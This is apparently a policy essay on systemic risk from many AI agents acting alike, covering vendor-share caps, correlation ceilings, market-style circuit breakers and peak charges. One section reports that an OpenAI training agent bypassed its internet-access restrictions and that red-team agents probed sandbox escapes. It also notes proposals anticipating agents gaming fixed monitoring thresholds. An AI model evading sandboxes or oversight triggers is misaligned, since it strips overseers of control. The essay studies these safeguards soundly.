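Broader rules are still under negotiation. pv magazine Deutschland's *ESMC-Dashboard* (2026) describes leaked plans for a revised cybersecurity law that left open a ban on Chinese inverters. A ban covering China and other countries that the Commission considers high-risk could affect about 14% of forecast European solar demand to 2030, according to *Ban on high-risk PV inverters to impact 14% of EU solar demand* (2026). *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a later draft that would target companies instead of countries.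 pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that an expert group advising the Commission wants restrictions on high-risk suppliers in every part of the market, from plug-in panels to large solar farms. The Commission has not adopted the group's view.

These measures classify suppliers as acceptable or unacceptable, but none of them caps the share an acceptable supplier can hold. If buyers had split the Chinese manufacturers' past sales among the remaining companies in proportion to their size, the largest share in Europe would have fallen only from about 32% to 24%. SMA, a German company, would have shipped about 84 GW instead of 30 GW, so a single break-in at SMA could have done far more damage. Banning suppliers by country of origin protects against a hostile government but does little for load diversity.

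DNV's own proposal comes closer to a cap, because it depends on how much capacity a company can control. Above a critical threshold, companies outside the EU could not control groups of devices remotely, either directly or through software updates, unless they were based in a jurisdiction with comparable security. Lithuania is exploring a related approach in which high-risk manufacturers rely on third parties for remote maintenance and updates. A manufacturer could still sell as many inverters, but it could not change them all itself. An AI deployer could get similar protection by having someone other than the provider host the model and decide when to update it, which is easiest when the weights are downloadable.

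Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have suggested something like a true cap for algorithms, a law against letting one company, or one company's algorithm, dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending (reported in Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*).

### A ceiling on correlation in finance

A regulator could limit how similarly vendors' products behave instead of counting vendors. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tentatively suggests this for systemically important financial firms, whose failure could damage the rest of the financial system. It suggests an initial limit of 0.5 on ρ, the number in its model that describes how much error the firms' AI systems share.

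The danger in the model is a feedback loop. Firms trade on the predictions of their AI systems, the trades move the price, and the new price influences the values that the systems predict next. If each round adds a fraction *r* of the round before, the total effect is 1 + *r* + *r*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen call this the systemic risk multiplier, and calculate the fraction as

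*r* = φρβ/λ′

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to values, and λ′ is how far a given order moves the price.

Reducing ρ from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. A shock that would cost investors 10% without feedback would cost 10.8% instead of 15.2%. But lower correlation accounts for only part of the improvement, because the calculation also adjusts the share of firms that use AI. If only ρ changed, *r* would fall from 0.34 to 0.15 and the multiplier to about 1.17.

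All these figures come from the model's calibration, and nobody has observed the multiplier in a market. Meng and Chen estimated ρ at about 0.60 and φ at about 0.70 from the quarterly holdings of American investment managers, which cannot show how AI systems react within a day. They consider their estimate of β, 0.28, the least certain because their method cannot distinguish between feedback and investors sensibly learning from prices. They describe the magnitudes as model-dependent and are confident only that less correlation means smaller extreme losses.

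In their own simulation of 500 institutions and 1,000 random traders over about 20 simulated years, limiting ρ to 0.5 brought only a modest improvement, which gives little support to the ceiling as a leading remedy. Volatility fell by 26% when firms had to give human judgement at least 30% of the weight in their decisions. A rule that slowed trading made the market less stable, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not take their place.

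A regulator could also easily apply the ceiling to the wrong quantity. In the model, each AI signal is the true value plus ρ times a common error, plus √(1 − ρ²) times the firm's own error. If the two kinds of error vary equally, the pairwise correlation between two firms' errors is ρ². The ceiling of 0.5 applies to ρ, so it corresponds to a pairwise correlation of 0.25, and a regulator who capped pairwise correlation at 0.5 would allow twice as much correlation as the model does. If Meng and Chen's estimate of 0.60 is right, the typical firm that uses AI already exceeds their ceiling.

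### Whether another vendor means another answer

A cap on vendor share relies on products from different companies behaving differently, which is only partly true of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. That result came from 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions called Helm. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random guessing.

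The team then estimated what made two models agree on their mistakes. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. So among the strongest models, which deployers most want to use, changing vendors removed little of the similarity. Vendors mattered more on HuggingFace, where sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8, compared with 5 for higher accuracy.

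Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A regulator who counted vendors would treat the two models as independent.

In a simulated job market, 20 firms used randomly selected language models to rank real résumés, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Part of the gap is legitimate, because all the firms advertised the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it.

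The team cites two studies from about the same time with compatible results. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another more than people's answers do. The results of the later reanalysis by Jo, Garg and Raghavan, which adjusted for question difficulty, are less worrying.

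Newer experiments are also inconclusive. Sharing a provider did not predict correlated trades in the study by Ross and colleagues, and OpenAI and Google models reacted almost identically to random identifiers in the Tokyo team's work. However, the Tokyo team also found that one data format synchronised GPT agents but not Claude agents. Whether a second vendor adds variety therefore depends on the task, and a deployer has to test it.

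### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan question whether monoculture is as harmful as its critics say. They focus on hiring, where critics usually complain that anyone a shared algorithm rejects once will be rejected everywhere. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs, one at each of 90 firms, and every firm uses the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on until the jobs are filled and ten people have none. If the firms used 90 different rankings, ten people would still be left without a job, though probably not the same ten.

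Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms has one real advantage, because several independent judgements contain more information than one, but they respond that a single algorithm can combine those judgements. In their simulations, firms judged 1,000 candidates of varying quality, with some error in each judgement. Firms that all used the average of everyone's judgements hired the best people. Firms that used their own separate judgements came close behind, and firms that shared one ordinary judgement did worst. They concede that averaging may be impractical, because someone still has to pay for the separate judgements.

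Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to using a single algorithm. An agent that looks for the best restaurant for its user will not try a doubtful one just to give later users information. If all agents share the same information, a good restaurant that starts with a few bad reviews may never get another chance. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple model with two options, that separate groups of agents identify the better option more often in the long run. But a small amount of randomness or variety in users' preferences can produce enough exploration without a second algorithm.

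The argument about hiring works because firms take turns and each can see who is still available. The agents in the two-server experiment had no such information, so monoculture reduced the number of completed jobs as well as changing who lost out. Hedden and Raghavan allow for this in a footnote about congestion, where firms' searches fail because they all pursue the same candidates, and that footnote is more relevant to load diversity than their main argument.

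Combining several models into one algorithm doesn't relieve congestion either. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents and ten suppliers, an average of several models might identify the best supplier more reliably than any one model, but all the agents would still order from that supplier.

### Shared blind spots

The critics' best reply concerns people whom every model misjudges. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several models all make the same mistake about one person. If five banks' models each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000 when their errors are independent, compared with 1 in 10 when the banks share a model.

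Hedden and Raghavan can answer that the banks would lend the money to somebody else. That answer assumes a fixed number of places or a fixed sum to distribute, and many agents' decisions involve neither. If every shopping agent wrongly classifies a small shop as fraudulent, no place opens up for another shop, and the small shop loses its customers. A few agents with a different model would have kept it in business. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people in such settings, and give the example of film awards, where every jury is free to honour the same actor.

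Using more models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Cohen and colleagues explain when they will. Some errors come from random choices made during training, so retraining on the same data can give a different answer, and companies can get variety cheaply. Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, and a bank trains its models on the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the data contain nobody from that group, leaving every model without evidence about it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples.

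If AI companies train their models on much the same public text, the models will share its gaps, and a cap on vendor share won't change that, however many companies there are.

### What diversity costs

The most direct drawback of a cap on vendor share is that some deployers must use a weaker model. Suppose the best model fails at 2% of tasks, its competitors fail at 4%, and everyone would choose the best one if they could. Under a 40% cap, 60% of the agents must use a competitor, and the average failure rate rises from 2% to 3.2%. In a population that handles 10,000 tasks a day, daily failures rise from 200 to 320.

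The benefit can be estimated with the earlier illustrative correlations of 0.5 between agents from the same model family and 0.2 between agents from different families. If three families have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the average correlation in a large population is about 0.30, and swings in total demand are 22% smaller than with one family. With very many families of equal size, the swings would be only 37% smaller, because the 0.2 correlation between families remains. Those 120 extra failures occur every day, while the smaller swings matter only when demand would otherwise exceed capacity.

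Using several models also requires more testing. Since the same traffic tip gave good results with one model and bad results with another, a deployer that uses three models has to test its prompts and messages on each of them. It may also have to test mixtures, because agents on different models can affect one another. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a fault such as discrimination is easier to detect and correct with a single algorithm, since the outcomes follow directly from one ranking.

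More suppliers also give attackers more targets. Suppose each AI provider has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. If one provider serves all the agents, an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of the whole population. If five providers serve a fifth of the agents each, the chance that an attacker controls at least a fifth is 4.9%. Having five providers is safer if the service that the agents use can cope with a fifth of them misbehaving. If the service would fail with only 10% misbehaving, having five providers makes a failure almost five times as likely. Similarly, dividing the inverter market among five companies with 49 GW each would give attackers five ways to exceed the 3 GW threshold.

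### Comparing the rules

Besides capping share or correlation, a regulator could oblige each deployer to keep a second model ready for use.

| Rule | What it limits | Information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on vendor share | Agents that depend on one provider | Each provider's share of the activity in a market | Models from different providers may behave alike |
| Cap on measured correlation | Agreement between agents' choices | Choices or test answers from many agents | The result depends on the test and the baseline |
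| Second model kept ready | Dependence on one provider's service | Whether each deployer has a working backup | Agents still act alike while the first model works |

A cap on vendor share is the easiest rule to explain, but it must specify what to count. A provider could account for 60% of the agents in a market but only 20% of their spending. It might also sell its model to companies that offer it under their own brands. Since most markets don't record which model placed each order, providers could not tell when they were approaching the limit.

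A cap on correlation addresses the problem directly but doesn't specify who has to change. If three banks' systems are all too similar, one bank can bring two of the three pairs below the limit by changing its system. The other two banks benefit without doing anything until a regulator looks at the remaining pair. The cap must also leave room for agreement on correct answers. Two models that are each right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, with independent mistakes, agree 90.5% of the time, so a limit on agreement would penalise them for being accurate. Limiting shared errors instead would avoid this, but regulators would need questions with known answers.

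Deployers could often meet a cap on the correlation between their agents' choices without changing models. If each agent makes a private random draw among equally good options, their choices become less alike with almost no downside, whereas adding a second vendor might make little difference. This favours a correlation cap where many options are about equally good. Random draws don't help when agents share a blind spot, because every option they consider may reflect the same mistake.

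The duty to keep a second model ready covers outages and faults serious enough that a provider must withdraw its model, and it leaves deployers free to use the best model on ordinary days. But when a provider fails, all its customers switch at once. Suppose providers A, B and C serve 60%, 30% and 10% of the agents, and A fails. If all of A's customers have chosen B as their backup, B's load triples. If they split between B and C in proportion to those providers' shares, both still face two and a half times their normal load. The duty would therefore have to spread backups across providers and ensure that they have spare capacity, or one provider's outage could bring down the others.

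The backup must also work with the deployer's prompts and tools, which the deployer can confirm only by using it. Meng and Chen suggest quarterly drills in which firms practise working without their AI systems. Deployers could similarly send a small share of their routine tasks, say 5%, to the second model all the time. They would notice when an update to either model broke something, and the backup's provider would have a steady reason to keep serving them.

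## Trading halts and circuit breakers for agent populations

A backup model helps a deployer when its usual provider fails, but not when agents on several models all react badly to the same event. An operator may then have to stop the agents, much as circuit breakers automatically halt trading in stock markets.

### How American stock markets halt

The United States has one set of trading halts for the whole market and another for single stocks. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor guide from the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains both. The market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

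| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The exchanges calculate the thresholds every day, and nobody has to judge whether a fall is justified. These halts are rare. The broker Moomoo's guide *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists one halt in 1997, under older thresholds, and four in March 2020, all at the 7% level.

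Circuit breakers tied to a market index can fail to trip when single stocks collapse. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded at one cent, but the market-wide breakers did not trip because they then required a 10% fall in the index. In the futures market, prices began to recover just after an automatic pause of only five seconds.

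The SEC approved a trial of single-stock halts a month later and a system of price bands in May 2012, according to its bulletin *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The bands work as follows:

1. Two data processors calculate the average price of a stock's trades over the past five minutes.
2. They set a band around that average, 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. A large company's stock with an average of $25 has a band from $23.75 to $26.25.
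3. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band.
4. If buyers or sellers are stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock must declare a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange.
5. The same exchange then reopens the stock, normally with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

The band follows the price, so it limits how fast a stock can fall but not how far, much as a ramp limit does. A stock that falls 1% a minute stays inside a 5% band because the five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price.

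The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the bands, counts 97,195 occasions on which a stock reached the edge of its band and 10,763 pauses. Nearly nine times out of ten, trading did not pause because the price recovered or someone filled or cancelled the order at the edge within 15 seconds. The committee sees no need to recalibrate the bands, but its members are mainly the exchanges themselves, and a count of pauses cannot show what prices would have done without them.

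A different rule will apply when exchanges start trading overnight, which they expect to do on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider price bands for those hours, usually 20%, and does not require automatic pauses. The listing exchange can choose to halt a stock, which then stays closed until the overnight session ends, when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers. If the stock reopened while few people were trading, its price could start falling again.

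### Whether a threshold attracts prices

The main empirical dispute about circuit breakers is whether a nearby threshold slows trading down or speeds it up. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes a possible speed-up called the *magnet effect*. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell at worse prices to get out in time, and their selling pushes the price to the threshold.

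*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier studies and finds no consensus on the magnet effect, in which prices accelerate towards a limit as they approach it. In data on 345 Taiwanese stocks, prices accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but evidence of acceleration towards the lower one was weak. A study of Korean stocks also found a magnet effect, while Arak and Cook found that Treasury bond futures prices tended to turn back. The effect is hard to isolate because a price close to its limit has usually been moving fast already and might have continued without any limit.

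China's market-wide circuit breaker is the best-known failure. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. On both days, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January.

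The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, while the first two American ones are six apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to hurry. This fits the magnet effect, but two days are too few to prove it. Investors also had bad economic news to react to, and prices continued to fall for weeks after the suspension. In the United States, the S&P 500 closed 12% down on 16 March 2020 but did not reach the second threshold, at 13%.

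Circuit breakers may work better when prices fall because of mistaken orders than when they fall because of bad news. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a fall caused by erroneous orders. A trading halt and a price limit stopped the fall about equally well, but under the price limit, unfilled sell orders piled up and kept the price from recovering. Halts may lose this advantage when the true value of the stocks has dropped, or when the rule covers an index instead of single stocks.

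Agents could be more prone to the magnet effect than people are. Suppose a service pauses all agents when it receives 5,000 requests in a minute, and publishes the running count. When the count reaches 4,500, an agent with an urgent task has reason to send its request immediately. If thousands of copies reason the same way, the count passes 5,000 within seconds. The driving agents in the two-road experiment reacted with similar uniformity to a warning about other drivers.

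### A tiered breaker for agent economies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The team, from Google DeepMind, has in mind a controlled market that agents may enter only with a registered identity. Monitoring software would watch for signs such as:

- volatility;
- a rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents;
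- one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources;
- the rate at which agents create new tools.

The response to an anomaly would start locally, with higher transaction costs or slower access for particular agents or parts of the market, and could extend to a pause on all non-essential agent activity. Each halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the anomaly. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

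The tiers matter because a halt can itself be a synchronised action, as the 50.2 Hz cut-off was for solar inverters. If agents answer customers or restock shops, stopping them all at once disrupts everyone who relies on them. Slowing them gradually reduces that disruption.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below a fixed threshold, so they recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret. Secrecy would also weaken the magnet effect, but it would prevent honest deployers from planning for a halt or checking that the operator had applied the rule fairly. An operator could compromise by publishing a range, say 4,000 to 6,000 requests a minute, and drawing the actual trigger from it every day.

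*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI overseers would enforce basic rules in real time and flag anomalies. Automated adjudication systems could then place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gathered evidence, and human experts would review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. All of this would depend on tamper-proof records of what agents did.

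Holding one account is a much smaller intervention than closing a market. It suits fraud, where a particular agent is at fault, better than synchronised action, where each agent may be acting reasonably and an overseer that examines them one at a time will find no reason to hold any account. AI overseers may also make the same mistakes as the agents if they run on similar models and read the same false report. Ordinary software that counts transactions would be a safer trigger.

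Neither paper tests its proposal or suggests numerical thresholds. *Distributional AGI Safety* also warns that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture the central controls. Whoever controls a system-wide pause could use it to stop a competitor's agents.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

In September 2026 OpenAI halted work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access. It first stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for those models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered agents as well as training.

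OpenAI itself decided to pause and set the conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run more security tests. It resumed reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and internal inference on 1 October. The 11 days in the title of the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* are counted from the day of the incident. The reference to internal inference suggests that the pause concerned OpenAI's own use of the models, so it probably did not test halting customers' agents.

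Business Standard reports that the original run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should stop. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, whereas a stock exchange would have paused a stock within seconds.

OpenAI based its decision to resume training on evidence rather than a fixed waiting period. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI itself triggered the halt, judged the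 evidence and ended the halt. Stock exchanges also halt their own trading, but they follow a published rule that the SEC has approved.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had already paused some training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: a security incident in July and preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. In both cases managers made a judgement, and no measurement triggered a pause automatically.

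Developers can tolerate an eleven-day delay in training because they can save a partly trained model and continue later. Few customers could leave their agents' work unfinished for that long.

### A single venue and a number to watch

American price bands work because they apply to every exchange. If only one exchange stopped trading a stock, sellers would go to the others. Agents that shop or make bookings on the open web can likewise switch to other sites whenever one website halts.

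Suppose 1,000 agents rank ten shops in the same order, and each shop can serve 100 of them. If each shop responds to the surge by refusing everybody for 15 minutes, the agents move down the list, closing every shop in turn, and nobody buys anything. If each shop instead serves 100 agents and refuses the rest, all 1,000 get their orders. A halt at a single website is therefore worse than a capacity limit, unless the orders are the danger.

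Agent populations also have no agreed measure that could trigger a halt. A falling share price reflects the combined effect of all the selling, but no single figure does the same for agents that book hotels, write software and send messages. The number of transactions is the obvious substitute, but a rise may only mean that a popular sale has started.

Correlation makes the right threshold hard to guess. In the earlier example, about 1,000 of 10,000 agents act in an average minute, and an operator who assumed they were independent might set a breaker at 1,200. If the agents shared a daily rhythm, they would trip it half the time without doing any harm. It is better to base the threshold on what the service can handle, which is 2,000 requests in this example.

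### Stopping halfway through a task

An exchange can stop at any moment because an unfilled order to buy shares changes nothing. Halts still hurt some traders, and one disadvantage *Critical Market Crashes* lists is that people cannot sell when they need to. Stopping an agent can do more direct harm because the agent may already have carried out part of a task.

Load diversity makes the damage from a sudden halt more predictable. Suppose 10,000 agents are each moving a customer from one hotel to another. Each task has eight steps of equal length, and during two of them the agent has cancelled the old room but not yet booked the new one. If the agents are spread evenly over the steps, a halt leaves 2,500 customers without a room. If they work in unison, it leaves either none or all 10,000 without one, depending on the step.

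Deployers can remove this danger by having agents book the new room before they cancel the old one. Database engineers use a stronger method, in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. This is hard to apply across a hotel, an airline and a bank that do not share a system.

An operator can also refuse new tasks and let agents finish the ones they have started. This works for an overload, where a few more minutes of traffic do little damage, but the operator must stop a theft in progress at once, even if that leaves other tasks half done.

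Stopping one agent may not stop the work, since the agent may have passed parts of the task to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track delegated work, and want safe ways to resume it if the interruption turns out to be unwarranted.

### Restarting without a second surge

A fixed-length halt gives every agent the same restart time. If agents know that a service reopens after 15 minutes, they may all return in the same second with the work that has piled up.

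Stock exchanges avoid some of the surge after a halt by reopening with an auction, in which buy and sell orders cancel out. Requests to a booking site do not cancel out, so booking sites have no direct counterpart to these auctions. Reopening is delicate even on exchanges. In the LULD Plan Operating Committee's 2025 figures, about 17% of pauses came in the first 15 minutes after the daily opening, which make up 4% of the trading day.

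Software circuit breakers have the same weakness on a smaller scale. After repeated failures, a program stops calling a service for a while, then sends one trial request and resumes fully only if it succeeds. If the breakers of 10,000 agents trip at the same moment and all wait 30 seconds, the service receives 10,000 trial requests at once. The waiting time needs jitter, as retries do.

A market operator can control the restart more precisely by first readmitting a random 5% of the agents. This keeps the load small and lets the operator check whether the cause of the halt has gone. In a population of 10,000, the first group would be 500 agents. If 400 of them order the same product within a minute, the full population would probably place about 8,000 orders for it, and the operator should not readmit the rest. As after a random delay, the returning agents must read current prices and stock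 before they act.

A halt can end after a fixed time or when a review supports restarting. A fixed time is predictable and hard to abuse, but the market can reopen with its problem unresolved, as it did under China's circuit breaker. A review can find the cause but has no set end. An operator could combine the two by letting the halt lapse after a set time unless a reviewer publishes a reason to extend it.

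### Exchanges, payment networks and providers

The conditions for a workable halt come together in only a few settings.

| Setting | Actions it can stop | Number to watch | Safe place to stop | Gradual restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchanges | All trading in a stock, under a common rule | Share prices | Yes, before an order is filled | Reopening auction |
| Payment network | Payments on that network only | Payment volume and fraud reports, with no agreed threshold | Partly, since a refused payment may leave an order unfinished | Possible, by approving payments in stages |
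| One provider's platform | Calls to the models it hosts | Number and type of calls, but seldom their effects | Seldom, because it cannot tell which tasks are half done | Possible, by readmitting accounts in stages |
| Open web | Nothing centrally | None | None in common | None in common |

Stock exchanges' trading halts already apply to every order, including those placed by AI agents. Payment networks are the most promising place to extend these halts. A network can hold a payment before any money moves, much like the temporary holds in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Payment holds would not stop agents that overload a website without buying anything, and a buyer could avoid a hold by switching to a different network.

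A model provider can stop many more kinds of action, but a halt would reach every customer's agents on the affected models, including those doing harmless work. Many deployers would switch to their backup provider within the same few minutes, which could overload it. Agents running on downloaded weights would keep running. A provider can reduce the damage by telling deployers in advance which calls it would refuse first, so they can design their agents to finish or undo a task when the refusals begin.

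## Peak charges and the cost that single deployers do not bear

A charge can work earlier than a halt, which takes effect after agents have begun to act together. It can influence a deployer's decision about which model to use and when to run it. Deployers have little reason to consider the harm these decisions can cause, because most of it falls on others. Economists call such harm an *externality*.

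Suppose 1,000 deployers each gain 10 by switching to the best common model, and each switch adds 0.02 to the expected loss of each of the 1,000, because a larger group of similar agents does more damage when it errs. A deployer that switches gains 10 and adds only 0.02 to its own expected loss, so it switches whatever the others do. Once all have switched, each has gained 10 but its expected loss has risen by 20, so it is 10 worse off than if nobody had switched. A deployer that switched back alone would give up 10 to reduce its expected loss by only 0.02.

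A charge of 19.98 per switch, equal to the cost to the other 999, would stop this. Unlike a ban, the charge would still let a deployer with a gain of 25 switch, which it should do because its gain exceeds the total harm of 20.

In practice the harm probably doesn't grow in proportion to the common model's share, because a few similar agents cannot overload anything. Suppose instead that each deployer's expected loss is 20 times the square of that share. If everyone switches, the loss is 20, as before. But the best outcome is for 250 deployers to switch, which gains them 2,500 in total and causes expected losses of 1,250 across the whole group. A charge on the common model should therefore start near zero and rise with the model's share.

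### Two firms and one shared ranking

Sharing an algorithm can cause harm even without a crash or any other unusual event. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two firms can each be right to prefer a more accurate shared algorithm and still end up with worse decisions than if neither had used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

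In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate in its ranking. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The two evaluators are independent and equally accurate, and the algorithm is more accurate than either. The argument runs as follows:

1. The firm that hires first cares only about accuracy, so it does better with the algorithm.
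2. The firm that hires second has a reason to want an independent opinion. If both firms use the algorithm, it gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it gets a fresh judgement of everyone who is left.
3. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose competitor used it would do better with its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, this advantage shrinks until the firm is indifferent.
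4. At that point, both firms would still do better if both used evaluators. A competitor with a less accurate ranking is more likely to leave a good candidate for the firm that hires second.
5. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm prefers it whatever the other does. Both adopt it, and both make worse hires on average.

An example with three candidates worth 100, 50 and 0 shows the size of the effect. It uses the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking error that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The evaluators rank the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.8%. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire.

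| | Competitor uses its evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor chooses, so both adopt it and get 61.8 instead of 62.1, a loss of about half a percent. This loss occurs only within a narrow range of algorithm accuracy. If the algorithm picked the best candidate more than about 60.5% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. If it did so less than about 59.3% of the time, a firm whose competitor used the algorithm would keep its evaluator.

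The proof depends on two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate in either ranking must on average be better than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and they hold for three candidates when the errors follow a normal or Laplace distribution. But with 15 candidates and Laplace errors, the first condition can fail, and copying the competitor's ranking can then be better than using an equally accurate independent one. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing an algorithm has no effect.

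Estimates of the loss from sharing a hiring algorithm vary. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with normally distributed errors in which the total value of the hires is about 4% lower, and one with three firms in which each firm's result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They can also construct cases in which bad hires cost more than they produce and the shared algorithm turns a positive total into a negative one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much total value can be lost in a similar hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. In a model by Peng and Garg, summarised by Hedden and Raghavan, the chance that firms with independent and equally accurate algorithms hire only the best candidates approaches 100% as the number of firms grows. The loss from sharing one imperfect algorithm may therefore be larger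 in a big market.

The hiring model fits agents that compete for unique items of uncertain quality, such as used cars or rental flats. The agents' owners could lose out even if every purchase went through and no website crashed. A deployer without its own evaluator can only switch to another company's model, and if that model tends to make the same mistakes, the deployer loses much of the benefit of independence.

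### Texas's charge on four peaks

Electricity grids have long charged for a similar externality. A *coincident-peak charge* is based on how much power customers draw when the whole system peaks, not on their own highest demand. The best-known example is in Texas, where the grid operator ERCOT uses four coincident peaks, or 4CP, to divide the cost of the transmission network.

The four peaks are the 15-minute intervals of highest demand in each of June, July, August and September. According to *ERCOT Transmission Costs and Rate Design* (2025) by NRG, a power company with an interest in the outcome, each local distribution company pays a share of the network's cost based on its area's demand at those peaks. It divides this cost among customer classes in the same way, and large businesses' bills also depend on their own demand at the peaks. In 2023 the charge was about $67,000 per megawatt,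 according to Grid Status' *Predicting Coincident Peaks in ERCOT's 4CP Program*. At that rate, a factory drawing 10 MW in all four intervals would pay $670,000 a year, and cutting to 2 MW in those intervals would save it $536,000.

*The response of large industrial energy consumers to four coincident peak (4CP) transmission charges* (Zarnikau and Thal, 2013) found that the largest industrial customers cut their consumption by up to 4% in response to these charges. They usually kept it down for two to three hours because they did not know which interval would count. Today they can buy forecasts. Vistra's *Using Less to Save More With 4 Coincident Peak* describes a service in which the electricity retailer sends enrolled customers a weekly outlook by email and, on likely peak days, the hours in which the peak could occur.

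The email is a shared input that can synchronise the customers who receive it. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* describes a loop in which large users predict a peak, cut their demand and so prevent that peak. Suppose demand would reach 80 GW at 5 p.m. and 78 GW at 7 p.m., and users with a combined 4 GW all switch off from 4 to 6 p.m. Demand falls to 76 GW at 5 p.m., but the users are back by 7 p.m., when the system peaks at 78 GW and they all pay. If users with 3 GW had switched off for the first peak and users with the other 1 GW for the second, the peak would have been 77 GW.

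The peaks are hard to predict. ERCOT (2024) reported that the June and July peaks that year fell on 30 June and 1 July. To avoid the July charge, a customer had to cut demand on the first day of the month, without knowing how hot the next four weeks would be.

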